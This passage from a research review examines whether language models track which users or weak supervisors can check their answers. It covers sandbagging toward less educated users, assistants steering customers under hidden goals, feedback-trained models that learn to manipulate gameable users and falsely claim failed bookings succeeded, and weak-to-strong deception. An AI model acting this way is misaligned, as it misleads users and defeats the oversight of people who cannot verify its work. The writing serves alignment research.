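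To test the order labels, the researchers copied activations from a second story into the first at the point where the model was about to answer. The correct answers were "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the first story. The copied activations must therefore have encoded a position in the story rather than a particular drink. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea".

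Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared stated beliefs with beliefs the model had to infer. Some prompts stated that Anna believes a cup is blue. Others described two people painting a cup in different colours and told the model which painter an observer saw. Changing who the observer saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B. The order of the painters varied, so the model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

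Stated and inferred beliefs occupied largely the same part of the activations, which the researchers call a value slot. Changing the slot altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief. A separate set of directions, active at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported reality or the belief. When the researchers removed the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 0.956 to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

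In one Qwen model in this experiment, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly identified whether the colour was someone's belief or the truth. Yet the slot there that controls the answer does not distinguish the two, and the model chooses between them at the question. Probing only the colour word would therefore have found the distinction in a place where the model does not seem to use it for this choice. A supervisor-error probe could have the same problem.

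These abilities appear to improve with model size. Steele and colleagues found that three models with 3 billion parameters failed the painting task or relied on word order, while three with 7 billion solved it. They also cite Trott and colleagues (2026), who tested 41 open-weight models and found that sensitivity to what characters know increased with size. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the painting task, so a current student is unlikely to be limited by a lack of basic belief tracking.

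### From a belief to a record of errors

Answering for a character and anticipating a supervisor both require the model to keep another party's view separate from the truth and apply it only when that party is relevant. The intervention results suggest that current models can do this.

In the stories, the answer is always a word in the prompt, and the model only has to work out which one. By contrast, the prompt doesn't contain a chemistry judge's verdict on a new answer about (R)-2-bromobutane, so the student would have to know what the judge tends to get wrong, recognise this answer as one of those cases, and work out the likely verdict. A belief is also about one fact, whereas competence covers many items the student has not yet seen.

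The evidence is also much weaker. A reader can infer what Noor believes from "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", but a student can infer little about a judge from a single verdict. In the earlier example, supervisor A gets 30% of easy chemistry items wrong and supervisor B gets 5% wrong. Each chemistry error that a student observes multiplies the odds that the judge is A rather than B by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each correct verdict multiplies them by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. If the judge makes 3 errors in 10 verdicts, the odds rise by a factor of 6³ × 0.74⁷, or about 25. This calculation assumes that the student knows both error rates in advance and can recognise an error, but a student in training usually sees only the verdict or the reward.

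The quirky models come closer in this respect, because they learned Bob's rule from thousands of examples rather than from a description. But their training taught them to answer as Bob, so a probe that reads Bob's answer from his prompts may be detecting the word the model is about to output. A student judged by Bob gives its own answer and would have to represent his likely verdict separately.

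## The same request from users who differ in what they can judge

In most chatbot conversations, the person who asks the question also judges the answer. An experimenter can therefore change the judge by changing what the prompt says about the user. Unlike Noor or Bob, this user receives the reply, so a model that tracks who checks its answers might answer different users differently.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Jimmy, a man from a small Texas town with little schooling. Two more users, one highly educated and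 one not, wrote in non-native English.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all got fewer TruthfulQA questions right for the less educated users than when the prompt had no biography. They also did worse for the non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for the less educated users. The evidence of a drop was weaker for Llama, and GPT-4's small drops may be due to chance.

The experiment builds on earlier work by Perez and colleagues. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) found that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, and called this sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this work used one dataset, described users only as very educated or very uneducated, and did not report accuracy when the user wasn't described. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the uneducated users got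 worse answers than usual or the educated users got better ones.

Both groups of researchers suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn to give such answers to people who resemble those raters. If so, the model would have learned something about where its raters make mistakes.

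### Checking, stereotype and register

There are at least two other explanations. A model might hold a stereotype and give worse answers to people from some groups whether or not they know the subject. It might also match the register of the prompt, because text in dialect or broken English is usually followed by more text of the same kind.

These explanations make different predictions. Jimmy can probably check an answer about carburettors better than Dr. Williams can. If a model gives worse answers where the user can't check them, Jimmy should get the better answers about engines and Dr. Williams the better ones about the brain. If the model is applying a stereotype about uneducated people, Jimmy should get worse answers on both subjects. If it is responding to his register, the gap should disappear when he writes in standard English. The accuracy figures from Poole-Dayan and colleagues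 average over subjects, so they cannot show whether the advantage reverses from one subject to another.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does help control for register. It used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, differing only in the user's education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
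|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

With the wording matched, GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell by 12 to 23 points with any biography, and it was higher for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so the biography itself may have distracted the model. Only Claude consistently did worse for less educated users. Its SciQ accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated user when both users were American, and 25.5 points lower when both were Iranian. A lack of schooling should limit what a person can check about equally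 in either country, so most of the 25.5-point drop seems to come from how Claude treated the combination of nationality and education.

Nationality also mattered among highly educated users. When given biographies based on those of real PhD students, Claude answered 72% to 76% of TruthfulQA questions correctly for the two Iranians and 81% to 82% for the two Chinese users, compared with 78% without a biography. A stereotype explains this difference better than the users' ability to check the answers, since there is no obvious reason why an Iranian doctoral student would be worse at checking them than a Chinese one.

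Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which the researchers defined as replies that chose none of the options. Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to discuss nuclear power, anatomy and drugs with some of these users but answered the same questions for others. Users can see when an answer is missing, so a refusal differs from a careless answer that they will fail to catch.

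Claude also sometimes answered as if it were the user. When asked about beating inflation, it replied that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". The biography was in the first person and came directly before the question, so the model may have treated it as a role to play. In that case, the lower accuracy would reflect what the character knows, much as it does for Bob in the quirky models, rather than what the user can check.

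One result fits the checking explanation better. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to provoke false answers, but not on the others. A less educated user might share the misconceptions behind the questions designed to provoke false answers. However, a model is also most easily led into error on these questions, so a general loss of accuracy could produce the same pattern.

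The register of a prompt can affect accuracy even when the prompt doesn't describe the user. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compares questions in standard American English with the same questions rewritten in other varieties of English. Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini all did worse on the rewritten questions in three benchmarks. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the main comparison includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, so rewording could lower its score but not raise it. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that replies tend to match the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt, but contain few grammatical errors even when the prompt has many.

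### Tests on newer models

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, varied stated identity and dialect separately. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to respond in one sentence to 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Stating that the user was Black made the models refuse more often, while writing the instruction in African American Vernacular English instead nearly eliminated refusals. A biography like Jimmy's contains both a stated background and a dialect, so its overall effect could combine two opposing ones. The study measured refusals, tone and similarity to a Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show which users got more accurate answers.

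*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) asked six commercial models for advice on quitting smoking, using twelve descriptions of the user, and counted how many of seven kinds of basic fact each reply contained. Five of the six models gave fewer of these facts to users who claimed expertise than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 2.74 for experts and 4.17 for novices. GPT-5.5 was the exception, averaging 4.92 for experts and 4.72 for novices.

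A model that took less care with users who couldn't check its answers should have given novices worse replies than experts. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models leave out basics that an expert already knows. If so, a model could use what it represents about users' knowledge to tailor its replies to them, without exploiting their ignorance. Differences between the experts and novices in occupation and smoking history could also explain the result. So could the way the researchers counted facts, since searching for set phrases may miss facts expressed in technical language.

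### A disclosed weakness and its opposite

Giving a model a goal that conflicts with the user's interests helps test whether it exploits a weakness. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models acting as customer service assistants. In each of their 540 scenarios, the assistant advises a customer who has two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. They asked each model 20 times which option it would choose, and kept only scenarios in which it had a clear preference. They then told the assistant, in instructions hidden from the customer, to steer the customer towards the other option.

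Each customer's message disclosed one of four situations or its opposite. One pair was "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The other pairs concerned distress and calm, low and good knowledge of the subject, and having nobody or somebody to talk to. Each model wrote two replies for every combination of scenario, situation, side of the pair and type of instruction, which gave 619,600 replies.

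Two language models then judged whether each reply exploited the disclosure, meaning that at least one sentence used it as a reason or as pressure to take the option, to decide at once or to stop asking others. Expressing sympathy did not count. From the share of replies that did this, Jiang and colleagues calculated a targeting effect:

τ = (e_goal,weak − e_none,weak) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

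Here e is the exploitation rate, and the labels show whether the assistant had a goal and whether the customer disclosed the weakness or its opposite. The formula is a difference-in-differences because it compares two changes. The rates in this example are invented.

| Customer's statement | No goal | With goal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 4% | 26% | 22 points |
| Money is not an issue | 2% | 13% | 11 points |
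| I don't understand these things | 3% | 13% | 10 points |
| I know how these things work | 4% | 17% | 13 points |

For money, τ is 22 − 11 = 11 points. The goal increased exploitation of tight money by 22 points, but it also increased exploitation by 11 points when the customer had no money worries. Comparing only the two groups with a goal would give 26 − 13 = 13 points, which includes a 2-point difference that existed without the goal. For low knowledge, τ is 10 − 13 = −3 points, because the goal increased exploitation of low knowledge by 10 points and exploitation of the opposite statement by 13.

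The simple goal was an instruction to get the customer to choose the option. The hidden version added an instruction to sound neutral. The reward version offered points for success and included an instruction to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

| Models and instruction | Distress | Tight money | Low knowledge | Nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, simple goal | +6.7 | +10.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
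| Nine open models, hidden | +0.4 | +10.2 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Nine open models, reward | +11.6 | +15.8 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| Six closed models, simple goal | +8.7 | +9.0 | −6.8 | −0.6 |
| Six closed models, hidden | +7.0 | +14.9 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Six closed models, reward | +11.9 | +10.8 | −8.2 | −0.4 |

Low knowledge is the situation closest to being a poor judge, and the open models exploited customers with low knowledge 3.4 points less than their controls (95% interval 2.3 to 4.5). They exploited customers in distress 6.7 points more than their controls, and customers short of money 10.4 points more. If the assistants were targeting customers who would miss a bad argument, they should have exploited those with low knowledge more than the controls. Instead, they exploited them even less when the instructions included a reward and directed the assistant's attention to the customer's beliefs.

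This is evidence against one kind of targeting, but the measure could miss the kind that matters most here. A reply counts as exploitation only if it openly uses the customer's statement. An assistant could take advantage of a customer's ignorance without mentioning it, by leaving out a drawback or stating something false. A better test would compare the accuracy of replies to customers who knew the subject and customers who didn't.

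The control statements also affect the result. A customer who claims to know how these things work gives the assistant a chance to flatter them, such as "since you know the field, you'll see the value in this". The experiment has no baseline of customers who say nothing about their knowledge, so the negative effect could mean that the assistants held back with ignorant customers, or that they made more use of other customers' confidence.

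The increases in exploitation may also depend on how well a disclosure suits the sales pitch. In the open models, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was a costlier or faster option, but by only 1.7 points when the goal was to skip a protective step such as a medical check. Tight money raised it by 5.7 points for the costlier or faster option and by 12.7 points for skipping protection. Skipping a step often saves money, so an assistant can use a customer's money worries to argue for it. An assistant could produce this pattern by choosing whichever argument fits, without estimating who is easy to persuade.

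The models also differed greatly. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the assigned option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini did push it, but under the simple goal it exploited tight finances 6.7 points less than its control did. The exploitation labels are somewhat unreliable, since the two judges' agreement was only 0.60, where 1 is perfect, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels that both judges gave.

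### Learning which users to fool

The assistants in that study received their goal from the prompt. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on its users' ratings. They put Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, some of whom wanted help with problems such as smoking or gambling. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

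Some users were "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful replies good ratings. The trained model encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when only 2% of users were gameable. After that training, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's, so its good behaviour with most users had hidden its harmful behaviour with a few.

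The prompt described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who make their own decisions. The model that produced the ratings also received different instructions for each group, so that only the gameable users rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The trained model could therefore tell from the description which kind of user it had, and the ratings rewarded it for treating the two kinds differently.

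In the evaluation-conditioned training that Harris and colleagues studied, each prompt described the evaluator's weakness. Williams and colleagues show that a model can also learn from ratings alone which users will reward bad behaviour, even when the cue that identifies those users doesn't describe a weakness. In one variant, the gameable users differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue. The model learned to mistreat the gameable users faster than it did when the prompt described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

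The colour result shows why susceptibility cued in the text is different from competence at checking. The model needed to learn only that encouragement gets good ratings when the user likes red, which doesn't require knowing which mistakes the user would miss. The gameable users also approved of replies because they were told what they wanted to hear, not because they failed to notice factual errors, and this was true whether the subject was cigarettes or lottery tickets. A user with limited competence would catch errors on some subjects and miss them on others.

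Another variant removed the cue from the opening messages, so that the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. In a population that was half gameable, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. If the same rates held with 2% gameable users, only about 7% of the harmful conversations would be with a gameable user:

0.02 × 0.75 / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.07

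Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change as the share of gameable users falls, because harmful replies would be rewarded less often. Still, a model seems to need a clear cue to target a small minority precisely.

The way real users word a question may not show how well they can judge the answer. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a study in which people took an exam with help from an AI assistant. Experts were more likely than novices to notice when the assistant made something up. Yet the novices' questions were longer, contained more jargon and were judged to show more expertise, apparently because novices copied the wording of the exam. A model that inferred competence from how a question was written could therefore take the novices to be better than the experts at checking its answers.

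Another part of the training is more relevant to users' ability to check the model's claims. Some simulated users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The lie worked because users couldn't check it, but this was true of every user, so the model could have learned it as a fact about bookings rather than about users. If half the users had been able to see the tool's output, the experiment could have shown whether the model lied only to those who couldn't.

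### Reading the user from activations

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a model represents about its users. A model that represents gullibility could give each user in the experiment the same answers as a model that has only linked a word in the biography to a way of replying. Equal treatment is also inconclusive, since a model may represent a difference between users without acting on it. If a model gave Jimmy better answers about engines and Dr. Williams better ones about the brain, that would show that it combined the user's description with the subject, but not whether it had estimated what each user can check or only matched related words.

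Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to recover these attributes. The three-level education probe reached 0.96 accuracy. The probes were more accurate in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were not simply detecting features of the text.

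Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by predicting the same attributes from short sequences of words and letters in the users' messages, without using the model. The accuracy was 0.97 for education and close to that of the published probes for each of the other attributes. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could not reliably judge education from these conversations unless the user stated it, so the word patterns may include quirks in how a language model imitates people with more or less schooling. Garg notes that the probes' accuracy can't establish that Llama has a user model, though this result doesn't show that it lacks one.

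Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy, which might have come from wording alone. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in layers 20 to 29 to make the model treat the user as more or less educated. They then asked GPT-4 which of two replies was meant for which user. With probes trained at the end of the user's message, GPT-4 matched all 30 pairs correctly. Information along the probes' directions can therefore affect replies.

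The test shows that the replies suited different users, but not that they differed in accuracy. One example suggests that the facts the model states can change too. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A poorer user is not obviously worse at checking flight times, so this looks more like a stereotype about what the user can afford than a judgment of the user's competence.

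Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied expertise directly in three small models. They took the average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The result is a direction e, and the expertise score of a prompt is

E = h · e / ‖e‖

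where h is the activations at the end of the prompt. None of the sentences mentioned a profession, so the direction could not depend on vocabulary from a particular field.

They then asked questions from 20 occupations and varied the user's stated job. The score was higher in nearly every case when the job matched the question, as when a developer rather than someone from an unrelated field asked how to reverse a linked list. A job that raised the score on every question could not easily produce this result, because the same job could match some questions and not others. A supervisor swap is meant to find this kind of reversal, where the job that gets the higher score depends on the question.

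It is the most promising internal evidence among these studies, but it has a simpler explanation. The activations may encode an association between "developer" and "linked list", and the expertise direction may partly reflect that association. Also, someone who asks how to reverse a linked list presumably doesn't know how, whatever their job. The score might still predict which answers a user can check, but testing this would require a record of the user's mistakes.

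Fuentes and Mueller also added multiples of e to the activations. Moving them towards "expert" raised the reading level of the answers in the two larger models, and moving them towards "novice" lowered it. In a separate task where the model decided whether to hire a job applicant, adding the direction raised the smallest model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. The direction can therefore affect decisions as well as vocabulary.

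But the model may not normally rely on a direction, even if intervening on it changes a decision. In Llama-3-8B, subtracting the direction reduced the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet without any intervention, the applicants the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Neither reading level nor hiring shows whether an answer is correct, so the experiments don't show whether making a user look like a novice causes more errors, or whether a novice would miss those errors.

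## Students trained by weak supervisors with different blind spots

In weak-to-strong training, the prompt usually doesn't mention the supervisor, so the student can learn about the supervisor only from the supervisor's labels. Supervisors with different blind spots make different labeling mistakes, and an experimenter can compare how each set of mistakes affects a student.

Burns and colleagues looked for copied mistakes by measuring how often a student and its supervisor gave the same answer to new questions. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that repeats none of its errors can agree with it on at most 70%. If the two agree on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's error on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of the supervisor's errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students repeated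 some errors.

A student can repeat its supervisor's error without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. A fall in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying, because difficulty alone does not explain why more training would make a student worse at a task. When Burns and colleagues trained students much larger than their supervisors, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping each student at its best point would have raised the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks.

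Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, suggests that pretraining may have given the student a strong prior in favour of the truth. This could counteract training on the labels, which pushes the student towards the supervisor's rules of thumb because it can lower its loss by modelling the supervisor's inaccuracies. When EleutherAI used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve.

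EleutherAI also trained probes to predict the supervisor's labels from the strong model's activations. The probes mostly did poorly, but the researchers scored them against the correct answers, so the results don't show how well the activations predict the supervisor's errors.

### Errors that a student can reproduce

Burns and colleagues also tested how much the kind of supervisor error matters. They recorded the activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ questions, without training it further. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k activations for each question, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the other activations a weight of zero.

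The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right. In a second version, the researchers started with the correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and kept the reproducible ones.

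The activations in this experiment came from a model that had no contact with the supervisor, so they contain no information specific to the supervisor. Everything the student learned from the supervisor is in its classifier's weights. A student can therefore repeat a supervisor's errors on new questions without representing that they are errors or that the supervisor made them.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. One set came from a real weak model. For the others, they flipped correct labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where a strong model was least confident, or on those it answered correctly with most confidence. How much of the performance gap students recovered varied widely between the sets. Students learned to reproduce the errors on long prompts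 much faster than the weak model's errors, presumably because prompt length is easy to detect.

Students copy their supervisor most completely when the prompt contains its verdict. When the researchers used the supervisor's label to add text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, the average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student only needed to repeat a word, so the result shows how readily students imitate a supervisor when imitation is easy, but not whether they can represent its competence.

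### Errors on items the supervisor does not know

A student that represented its supervisor's limits might behave well where the supervisor could check it and badly elsewhere. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, call this weak-to-strong deception. Their models had to choose the less harmful of two replies. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Later experiments added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models.

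The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model on correct labels and counted an item as known to the model if the copy gave the correct reply a probability of at least 0.75. They then trained strong students on a weak model's labels, with and without a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version of this conflict, the student received an extra reward for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already favored that reply. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 examples that rewarded helpfulness.

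Call an item lost if the student gets it right without the conflicting objective and wrong with it. Then

deception score = (lost items that the student knows and the supervisor does not) / (all lost items)

In the first experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. The score rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. Stronger students know more items that the supervisor doesn't, which would raise the score even if the student lost items at random. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the score with the share of all items that only the student knows. The score grew faster than that share, and they conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

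This comparison uses the wrong baseline, because a student can lose only items that it would otherwise get right. Suppose that 30% of all items are known only to the student and that, without the conflict, it gets 90% of these and 70% of all items right. Out of every 100 items, it could then lose 70, and 27 of those are known only to the student. Losing items at random would therefore give a deception score of 0.39, not 0.30.

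There is also a simpler explanation for where the losses fall, which doesn't require the student to represent the supervisor's limits. On items the supervisor doesn't know, its labels are often wrong or close to 50–50, so the student has had less reliable training on similar items. A competing reward would therefore probably overturn the student's right answers on those items first. The extra reward for harmful replies makes this more likely, because it applies only when the student already leans towards the harmful reply.

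Yang and colleagues trained only on labels that were correct and that the supervisor was confident about, but this did not reduce the deception score. This seems to count against wrong labels as the explanation. However, the training set also left out the items the supervisor was unsure of, so the student may have been insecure on them because it wasn't trained on them. Adding a model of intermediate strength between supervisor and student did lower the score, possibly because the intermediate model was harder to deceive or because it supplied better labels.

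If a stronger supervisor's blind spots are a subset of a weaker one's, comparing students trained by each cannot show whether a student represents its supervisor's competence or task difficulty. Replacing the smallest GPT-2 model with the largest then mainly moves the cut-off along a single scale of difficulty. A better test would use two equally accurate supervisors with different blind spots, and check whether the items on which the student loses accuracy change with the supervisor.

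Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) come slightly closer to such a test in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. They trained all the students in the same way, by reinforcement learning on a weak model's preferences, but varied how the weak model had been trained. They then measured how many of each student's errors were made confidently on items where the weak model was unsure.

| Dataset | Weak model trained by fine-tuning | Weak model trained by reinforcement learning |
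|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.019 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.162 | 0.073 |

The weak model with the higher figure on one dataset had the lower figure on the other. This suggests that how a supervisor learned can affect where its student fails, even if the student's training method is the same. However, the researchers did not match the weak models on accuracy, and the measure depends heavily on the student's confidence. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the variance in confidence scores was more than five times as large for the student with the higher figure, so that student had many more chances to be confidently wrong. Confidence explains less on HH-RLHF, where the student with the higher figure had the smaller variance.

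### Specialised supervisors

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) used weak image classifiers with different specialities to supervise a much stronger image model. They divided the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, among two, four or eight supervisors. With eight, each supervisor covered 125 kinds.

The student first trained on the labels of a weak generalist. For each new photograph, the method chose the specialist whose output was closest to the student's current answer, and the student trained on that specialist's label. The researchers repeated this with increasingly narrow specialists, discarding labels that differed too much from the student's predictions. Using eight specialists improved the performance gap recovered by more than 15% compared with using the generalist alone. The assignment method achieved about two thirds of the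 improvement in label accuracy that perfect assignment would have given.

A student can produce these assignments from a rough guess about the subject, so they don't show that it knows what each supervisor is good at. Suppose a student mistakes a husky for a wolf, and one specialist covers both animals. That specialist will probably give "wolf" a higher probability than a specialist in vehicles does, so the method chooses the animal specialist, which can then supply the right label. The student contributes only its guess. The method compares that guess with the specialists' predictions outside the student, and it measures agreement rather than competence, so it would also choose a supervisor that shared the student's mistake.

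Other methods depend on the student's knowledge rather than the supervisor's. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly, and so whether it needs the weak label. Such a classifier could improve training considerably without containing any information about where the supervisor makes mistakes.

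Supervisors can also teach a student things it doesn't know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that students improve more when their errors overlap less with the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). To find out why, the researchers divided test items by whether the supervisor was right and whether a strong model trained on correct labels was right. Weak-to-strong students gained partly from knowledge the strong model already had and partly from knowledge only the supervisor had. So if students trained by different specialists differ, the cause may be correct knowledge they learned from the specialists as well as errors they copied.

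### What a linear student inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive exactly which errors pass from supervisor to student in a simple case. They treat the right answers to all possible questions as a vector f, and the supervisor's answers as f + e, where e is the supervisor's error. The squared length of an error vector is the mean squared error. The student can represent only the vectors in a certain subspace. Let P be the projection onto this subspace and Q the projection onto everything perpendicular to it.

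With enough data, a student trained on the supervisor's answers learns P(f + e), the closest vector it can represent. Its error is then

P(f + e) − f = Pe − Qf

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add:

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

supervisor's error = ‖Qe‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The term ‖Qf‖² is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits Pe, the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and filters out the rest, Qe. It beats its supervisor if ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

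Li and Cai give a two-dimensional example in which they average the errors over two supervisors, but each supervisor alone gives the same numbers. Suppose the student can represent only the horizontal direction and would have a squared error of 2 if trained on correct labels.

| | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error (horizontal, vertical) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Supervisor's squared error | 5 | 5 |
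| Squared error the student inherits | 1 | 4 |
| Student's squared error | 3 | 6 |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but the first one's student is better than its supervisor and the second one's student is worse. Matching two supervisors on accuracy therefore does not match what their students inherit. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear regression with many variables, in which the student inherits the teacher's errors in full in the directions it has learned and suppresses them in the others.

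Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can determine which supervisor is better for a student. They construct two supervisors and two possible sets of right answers. Each set is consistent with everything the supervisors and students output. From their formulas, we calculate that the two students' squared errors are 4.25 and 8.25 under one set, and 8.25 and 4.25 under the other. Liu and Alahi's assignment method also uses no correct labels during the student's training, so it must rely on the student's first guesses being roughly right.

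The formulas hold only for squared error and for students that learn linearly, so they don't cover a language model whose internal layers all change during fine-tuning. Li and Cai tested the formulas only on synthetic data.

### Errors that a student filters out

A student may still have information about the errors it does not inherit. In the linear case, a linear probe on the same features could not recover Qe itself, but a supervisor-error probe only has to predict whether the supervisor is wrong, whatever the direction of the error.

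Suppose a supervisor scores law answers perfectly but scores every chemistry answer one point too high or too low, at random. None of the student's features predicts the direction of the error, so Pe is zero and the student inherits none of the supervisor's error. But the squared error is 1 on every chemistry answer and 0 on every law answer, so if the student's features include the topic, a linear probe can predict where the supervisor errs with an AUC of 1.

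Whether a student inherits an error also depends on the training method. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies a training signal for each word. They fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs, an error the students almost never made beforehand. Forward KL, a training objective that moves the student directly towards the teacher's choices, raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL, which scales each update by how likely the student already is to make a given choice, raised it by less than 0.05 points.

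The students started from the same checkpoints and had the same teachers under both objectives. They learned the error under forward KL, so its absence under reverse KL doesn't reflect a lack of ability. Some also learned it under reverse KL after five times as many steps. The teachers were stronger than the students, unlike in weak-to-strong training, but there is no obvious reason why the training objective would matter less with a weaker teacher.

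The fact that a student didn't inherit an error is therefore not enough to tell us whether it could predict that error. A student that answers every chemistry question correctly might still represent that its supervisor gets chemistry wrong, or it might represent nothing about the supervisor.

### Swapping the supervisor during training

Training students under different supervisors would test more directly whether a particular supervisor leaves a trace in its student. This requires two specialists with equal overall accuracy, each weak where the other is strong, like supervisors A (weak at chemistry) and B (weak at law) in the earlier example.

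The experimenter makes identical copies of one student. One copy trains on A's labels and another on B's, with the same questions in the same order. A third trains on correct labels, and a fourth is left untrained. The experimenter should repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because training runs can differ a lot, as they did for Harris and colleagues.

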